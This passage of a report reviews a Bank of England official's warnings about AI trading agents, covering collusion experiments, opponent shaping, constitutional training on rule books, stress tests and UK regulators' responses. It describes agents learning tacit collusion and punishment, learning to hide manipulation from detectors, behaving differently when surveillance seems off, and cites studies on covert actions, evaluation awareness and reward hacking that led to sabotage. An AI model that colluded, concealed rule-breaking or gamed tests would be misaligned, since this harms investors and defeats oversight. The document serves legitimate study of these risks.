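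This shows that the noisy-market result depends on how the algorithm learns. It does not refute the price-trigger result, because Tran and Yu used a market in which Dou and colleagues would also expect over-pruning. A trading firm might remove this bias if it can estimate what its other possible orders would have earned, and it would have a financial reason to do so. Otherwise, many firms' agents could share the bias, a danger that *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) also raises.

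### Experiments with neural networks and language models

The agents in Koulouris and Campajola's *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) are more like those in Hall's thought experiment. The researchers trained ten pairs of neural networks, in which each network had to sell 100 units of the same asset over ten periods. Every sale lowers the price for both, so each gains by selling before the other. The networks could see past prices and their own trades, but not their opponent's. All ten pairs learned to sell more slowly than competing traders would. As a result, both networks in each pair got a better price, though not as good as full cooperation would have brought.

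The researchers then forced one network to open with a larger sale, which would have been profitable if its opponent had not reacted. The opponent sped up its own sales over the next four periods. In all 10,000 test cases, the first network lost more from this reaction than it had gained from the larger sale. Training took 400,000 periods per pair, one-fiftieth as many as the shortest run with Q-learning speculators.

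Some critics of earlier experiments attributed high profits to algorithms that stopped exploring too soon. Koulouris and Campajola checked for this and found that their networks had tried sales above and below the competitive level at every step where they had a choice. Their study is good evidence that deep networks can learn to punish. But it had only two sellers and almost no random price movement, the conditions that make monitoring easiest. The punisher could also have earned more by retaliating less, so a perfectly calculating trader might not have carried out the threat.

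Agents with goals other than maximising their own profit may not cooperate. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2025) included one agent that tried to minimise its opponent's profit and another that could switch between doing that and maximising its own. The paper's subtitle describes the outcome as competition without collusion.

Language models have so far shown little sign of enforcing a cartel in trading. Tran and Yu found that none of the models they prompted to trade for profit punished a rival unless told to. They also trained a small model against copies of itself. In one market it made 1.15 times the competitive profit, as much as a cartel would. It did so only because it had learned to order exactly the number given as the asset's value, which it also did when trading alone.

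The results were different when the models set prices for goods. Tran and Yu trained a small model against a scripted rival that kept undercutting it, and the model learned to match the cuts. When copies of the trained model competed with each other, they kept prices high and made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs, although nobody had trained the model to form a cartel. Of the larger models that the researchers prompted but did not train, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions.

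A second 2025 study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji connects collusion with Hall's concern about shocks. According to Goldstein's slides for a 2026 European Central Bank forum, the study's simulated agents, which can plan ahead, learned to buy together and create a bubble, then sell together and cause a crash. Coordination like this would remove the protection that competition among predators offers in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's theory.

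### Hidden signals and opponent shaping

Hall saw collusion as part of the broader problem of emergent communication. Agents that train together may develop signals that nobody designed and people cannot interpret. In a market, the signal might be a pattern of small orders that other agents have learned to respond to, and a supervisor could see every order without understanding what the pattern meant.

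The collusion experiments offer little direct evidence for this worry, because the speculators and the neural networks coordinated through prices alone. When Tran and Yu let language-model traders send each other messages in plain English, about 80% of the messages proposed acting together, but none of the traders made threats or punished a deviation. Readable messages can therefore mislead a supervisor too, in this case by suggesting a cartel that the traders did not enforce.

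Hall's other worry was opponent shaping, in which one agent steers what another learns. He cited a 2017 paper by Jakob Foerster and colleagues, *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. An ordinary learner adjusts its own settings, θ₁, to increase its reward, V₁, while treating its opponent's settings, θ₂, as fixed. Foerster's method instead increases:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

Here Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step, which depends partly on what the first agent does. The first agent therefore considers how its behaviour will affect what the other learns. According to Tran and Yu, ordinary learners betray each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while learners like the first agent play tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move.

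A trading agent could use the same approach to teach a rival that aggressive trading leads to losses. Hall feared that such interactions might change an agent's reward function as well as its behaviour. If the agent has a fixed reward, such as trading profit, only its behaviour would change, but that could still make earlier tests unreliable. Shaping works only on an opponent that is still learning, so a firm could protect its agent by freezing it, though the agent would then be slower to adapt. The shaping agent also needs to predict how its rival learns, which is much harder in an anonymous market than in a two-player game.

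### Collusion without an agreement

Competition law usually depends on finding an agreement, and these agents never make one. Dou and colleagues explain that US enforcement focuses on explicit communication or evidence of shared intent. The UK's Competition Act 1998 also covers "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination, but generally not firms that independently adapt to each other's behaviour. A trading firm might therefore defend itself with an argument close to Brown's objection to the word "collusion". The FCA's market-abuse rules might still cover some of the conduct.

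Extending the law to cover high profits alone could penalize firms that earn them through better information or a rival's mistakes. Tran and Yu's test could help distinguish these cases from collusion, but it requires a copy of the agents and a realistic simulation of their market. The remedy also depends on the cause. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting an algorithm's memory might prevent price-trigger strategies but make over-pruning worse. In a noisy market, an investigator might find only that agents trade less than would be profitable for them, without any agreement or threat of punishment.

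## Hall's proposals for training, testing and oversight, and what regulators did next

Regulators usually investigate misconduct after it has caused harm, and a neural network leaves them little evidence of why it traded as it did. Hall therefore wanted firms to train and test trading agents before release and to keep testing them afterwards. His suggestions covered training and control, alignment with regulations, and stress testing. He said he did not have perfect solutions and was offering these suggestions to start a conversation.

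### Training, monitoring and control

Hall wanted firms to train a deep trading agent extensively, partly on examples designed to fool it. He also wanted them to test it in a multi-agent sandbox, a closed simulated market that it shares with other trading agents. Recorded prices cannot replace the sandbox because they do not react to the agent's orders. In a sandbox, a firm could run ten copies of Val together, cut the price by 5% and see whether they all sell. It could also put Flo among traders with stop-loss limits and see whether Flo learns to trigger those limits.

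A sandbox is realistic only to the extent that the other agents in it behave like those in the live market. Firms are unlikely to share profitable models with rivals, so a firm might test Flo against copies of Flo and a few old strategies, then release it into a market with agents it wasn't tested against. An exchange or regulator could run a shared sandbox, but firms would have to trust it with their models.

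Hall wanted live trading agents to have tight risk and stop-loss limits, a kill switch, and people watching for erratic behaviour. These controls mainly protect the firm from an agent that misreads prices, and they have to work fast. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in 2012 while its staff tried to work out why its software was sending faulty orders.

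The controls do less for the market as a whole. Stop-loss limits can start a chain of forced sales. A kill switch stops an agent's orders but leaves its positions, which someone then has to hold or sell, perhaps during a panic. If several large firms switch off their agents at the same time, the market may lose its buyers when it most needs them.

UK law already required much of what Hall proposed. Since 2018, rules that Britain inherited from the EU had required investment firms to test trading algorithms away from live markets, limit the size and price of orders, monitor trading in real time, and be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. Hall's sandbox would add tests against other learning agents, which the rules did not require.

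Common methods of interpreting a neural network estimate how much each input contributed to its decision. The Bank and the FCA support this work, but Hall warned that the same simplified explanation can fit several networks that differ in subtle ways. Suppose two models both seem to buy when prices fall and volatility is low, but after a 10% fall, one keeps buying and the other suddenly sells. A manager who knows only the explanation cannot tell which model the firm owns.

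Hall argued that the gap between a complex model and its explanation is "the manager's responsibility" if it causes a problem, because the manager chose that model over a simpler one. This gives managers a reason to prefer simple models unless the complex one is clearly better. But holding managers responsible cannot give them knowledge that nobody has, and the harm to other investors could far exceed anything a manager or firm could pay.

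The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk took effect on 17 May 2024, ten days after the speech. Under them, the regulator expects banks to keep a list of their models, have independent staff validate them, examine complex models more closely and make a senior manager accountable for the whole process. But the principles apply only to banks and large investment firms with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. They do not cover hedge funds or most specialist trading firms, which are among the most likely users of deep trading agents.

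### Training an agent on the rule book

While limits and kill switches restrain an agent from outside, Hall's second proposal was to change what Flo learns to pursue, so that it would not try to collude or deepen a crash.

He took the idea from *Constitutional AI*, a 2022 paper by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. They wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, and used it to train a language model in two stages. In the first, the model answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, criticised each answer against one of the principles and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second, the model produced pairs of answers, and an AI judge chose the one that better fitted the principles. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. People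 still have to write the principles, but they no longer have to judge each answer for harmfulness.

Hall suggested that regulators or exchanges could require Flo's constitution to include their rule books. If Flo planned to place large sell orders and cancel them before anyone could accept them, an AI judge would compare the plan with the rule against misleading orders and reject it, and the rejection would become training data. Hall was unsure that regulators needed to mandate this, because managers already have to ensure that their algorithms comply. He expected each firm to need its own version. He also wanted the training to continue, to stop the agent forgetting the rules and to correct any gap that emerged between its behaviour and regulators' intentions.

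The method suits an agent that can read. Anthropic's model could criticise its own answers because the answers and the principles were both in English. A network that turns prices into orders cannot do that, so its owner would have to translate the rules into penalties:

reward = profit − λ × violations

Here λ is the amount of profit that one violation cancels. Goodhart's law becomes a problem again because the agent learns to avoid whatever the firm's violation detector measures, which may not include everything the rule was meant to prevent.

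Hall saw that penalties can teach an agent to hide manipulation, and he wanted tests of whether it values compliance itself, "rather than just not getting caught". Suppose a manipulative trade earns 10, the detector catches it one time in 20, and the penalty is 100. The average score is 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5, so training favours the trade. If the firm raises the penalty to 400, the average falls to −10. The agent could then give up the trade and score 0, but if it finds a version that the detector catches only one time in 100, it scores 10 − 0.01 × 400 = 6, so the higher penalty has made concealment more valuable.

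A firm could twice give the agent the same opportunity to break a rule, once with surveillance apparently on and once with it apparently off. An agent that breaks the rule only when surveillance appears to be off has learned to avoid detection. However, an agent that recognises the test can pass it by following the rule both times.

Research on language models gives some support to both Hall's "cautious optimism" and his worry. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI models to read and reason about a written policy against deception, which is close to what Hall had in mind. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate at which o3 took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting important information, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often recognised the evaluations as tests, which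 itself made them less deceptive, so the true improvement may be smaller.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a sharper limit in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. Safety training on ordinary conversations improved its behaviour in conversation, but it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks by itself. A trading agent might therefore answer questions about the rule book correctly but still break the rules when it trades. Neither study involved an agent trained to maximise trading profit. Such training would put constant pressure on whatever the agent had learned about the rules.

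In a webinar for the UK's Academy of Social Sciences, Hall called finance a good test case for AI alignment because it has written rules to align with. The Academy's *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector* quotes him as saying that if AI cannot follow fairly clear regulations, aligning it with human morals will be much harder. He said success in finance might give some comfort about aligning AI in other areas.

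Finance may be a less complete test than this suggests, because an agent could follow every rule and still harm the public. UK market abuse law bans trades and orders, including algorithmic ones, that give misleading signals or push prices to artificial levels. In civil cases, the FCA does not have to prove intent. The law probably covers an agent that pushes a price down to trigger other traders' stop-loss limits. It is much less likely to cover one that sells because it infers from public information that others will soon have to, even though this could also deepen a crash.

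### Stress tests that look for hidden incentives

Stress tests usually check whether a firm would survive a shock. Hall wanted them also to reveal an agent's reaction function, particularly any hidden incentive to make a shock worse. Of his proposals, this one most directly addresses the danger that Flo behaves normally until a crisis.

Standard scenarios might miss such an incentive. If a simple model copes with price falls of 5% and 10%, it will probably cope with 7%, but the altered panda shows why testers shouldn't assume the same of a neural network. Hall therefore wanted testers to use adversarial techniques to create the scenarios. Suppose Flo behaves harmfully in one in 10,000 market conditions. A thousand random scenarios would have only about a 10% chance of including that condition (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). An adversarial search could start from a scenario in which Flo sells slightly more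 than expected, then adjust volatility and other traders' debts to make it sell more. This improves the odds of finding the harmful behaviour, but a search that finds nothing does not prove that the agent is safe.

Testers would also need to measure amplification. One way is to run the same shock with and without the agent:

amplification = price fall with Flo / price fall with a neutral trader in its place

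If the price falls by 6 with Flo and by 4 without it, the ratio is 1.5, so Flo has made the fall 50% larger. This ratio is only as reliable as the simulated market, and a firm could make its agent look harmless by assuming that many other buyers would step in.

Hall said tests had to continue because an agent's behaviour might change through forgetting or opponent shaping. A firm that retrains its agent every night can either test each new version, which is expensive, or freeze the agent between tests.

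The existing rules covered only part of what Hall proposed. They required firms to check that an algorithm would keep working in stressed markets and would not contribute to disorder. Firms also had to test their systems each year with twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months, but this mainly tested computer capacity. Guidance from IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators, already stressed continuous validation of AI, as the law firm Ashurst reminded clients in *Finance Regulatory Update* (2024).

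Hall added tests for harmful incentives. A firm has mixed motives for running them, because they might uncover behaviour that makes the firm money but hurts other investors. Regulators would have good reason to run some of these tests themselves or to see the results.

### How the press, lawyers and industry reacted

David Milliken reported for Reuters on the day of the speech that firms must avoid AI strategies that seek to profit from stoking instability. He noted that Hall's views were personal and his concerns largely hypothetical. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep? Bank of England warns against AI trading strategies* (2024) credited the warning to the Bank in its headline but attributed the views to Hall himself in the text.

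Lawyers treated the speech mostly as a restatement of familiar duties. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE speech Monsters in the deep* (2024), a legal blog's summary, repeated Hall's point that regulators should reduce the risks while enabling the benefits. Ashurst thought the speech repeated many of the regulators' earlier themes, such as proper sign-off for AI and monitoring of its output. The firm told clients that responsibility for AI usually falls to the executive in charge of operations under the UK's senior manager accountability regime, and that regulators had not created a dedicated AI role.

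That executive may not be the trading manager Hall wanted to hold responsible. The regime partly addresses this by requiring firms to certify each year that the people who approve trading algorithms are fit for the job. But when a model's harmful behaviour comes from its training, a firm could still face an argument over whether the trader, the developer or the operations chief should have caught it.

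Global Trading published an industry reaction from Oliver Blower, a former trader at Merrill Lynch and Barclays who ran VoxSmart, a financial technology company. Blower agreed that trading desks should be cautious but said investment banks "can ill afford to ignore" AI. He thought it could combine information from across a bank and help overcome old problems with pricing and illiquidity in bond markets. His role gave him a commercial interest in banks adopting such tools. His example also concerns software that informs people's decisions, so it does not address Hall's worries about agents that trade by themselves.

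### The dispute over "wait and see"

On 15 October 2025, Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, according to Les Commons's article *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He said possible risks included herding and closer links between important sectors such as trading in gilts (UK government bonds). The Bank's task was to monitor whether AI use was growing as it expected and whether it had missed any risks. If the Bank became concerned, it would tend to speak first to the firms involved and then to regulators.

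In its report, which UK Parliament's *AI in financial services* (2025) dates to 20 January 2026, the committee accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability* notes that the committee also recommended stress tests specific to AI. This recommendation resembles Hall's third proposal, but that does not show that the committee took the idea from him.

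The Treasury, the Bank and the FCA all rejected the criticism in responses that the committee published on 16 April. They argued that existing rules already apply to AI and that they would intervene in proportion to the risk, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject Treasury Committee's claims on wait and see approach* (2026). The Treasury also said it expected to designate "critical third parties" during 2026, meaning suppliers, such as large technology companies, whose failure could disrupt the financial system. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the Treasury agreed with the committee that safe adoption of AI offered significant opportunities. In the Bank's reply, dated 1 April, Sarah Breeden pointed to its scenario analysis and simulations of herding.

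The Bank of England had a fair defence on research, because in April 2025, nine months before the committee's report, it had set out the FPC's plan to track AI risks through regular surveys, market intelligence and a consortium of outside experts. The committee had a stronger case on rules, since the authorities were relying on frameworks written before firms could use AI agents. In June 2026, Breeden herself said that those frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated governance might be needed.

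### Human approval and market-wide kill switches

Breeden also said that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes was "unlikely to be realistic". This is consistent with Hall's proposal that a manager should watch the agent, be able to stop it and answer for its behaviour. None of this requires a person to approve each order, which would make high-speed trading impossible. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported in *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026) that Breeden, too, wanted a human to be responsible for a model. She compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and act differently when someone is watching.

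She went beyond Hall's proposals for individual firms and asked whether markets need guardrails such as circuit breakers or kill switches, which could limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A halt could end a chain of forced sales, but it would also stop traders who might have bought. The prospect of a halt can also speed up selling. China suspended its market-wide circuit breaker for shares within a week of introducing it in January 2016, after investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. An agent like Flo might learn to exploit that rush. Halting gilt trading would also be difficult, because dealers and investors mostly trade gilts directly with one another, so no single exchange could stop the market.

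Breeden also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. Hall wanted agents to follow the rule book, but Breeden's idea might also discourage harmful behaviour that the rules allow. It would be harder to implement, because one agent's effect on market stability depends on what all the others do, whereas a firm can count breaches of a rule. A firm could earn more by giving stability less weight than its rivals did, so regulators would probably have to set a common standard.

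Breeden's speech overlaps considerably with Hall's, and the two serve on the same committee. But her speech does not cite his, and markets had used circuit breakers and kill switches long before 2024. The clearest documented evidence of Hall's influence is the FPC's April 2025 report, which cites him.

In September, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026). The FPC said at the time that AI was increasing risks to financial stability and making them more intertwined.

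### The warnings of November 2026

Hall returned to the subject on 11 November in a speech called "Principals and Agents". In economics, a principal is someone who delegates a task to an agent whose interests may differ. The Bank of England's *Speeches* feed lists the event as the CFM-Imperial Workshop on Quantitative Finance, which Deutsche Bank hosted.

Jakubowski's summary the next day listed the threat to liquidity as a danger separate from collusion and amplified volatility. In 2024 Hall had treated lower liquidity mainly as an effect of collusion in a simulated market, so the emphasis seems to have changed.

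Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* said that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to align and control both individual agents and groups of interacting agents. This supports a premise of Hall's argument, but the report tied these developments to cyber and operational risks and to the financial system's reliance on the same technology and suppliers. It did not present them as evidence that trading agents had colluded or worsened a crash.

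Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) also reports the FPC's view that, as firms give agents more authority, the agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments. This would leave firms and regulators less time to respond, even if each agent did what its owner intended. The committee thought that the use of agents in the most important financial functions was still limited, and it wanted safeguards to develop as agents became more independent.

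In the October survey by the Bank and the FCA, 46% of the firms that completed it in full had agents that could act within defined restrictions and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, compared with the 2% that allowed broad autonomy. Many firms had therefore already gone beyond using agents only for advice, though these figures cover all kinds of financial work, not just trading.
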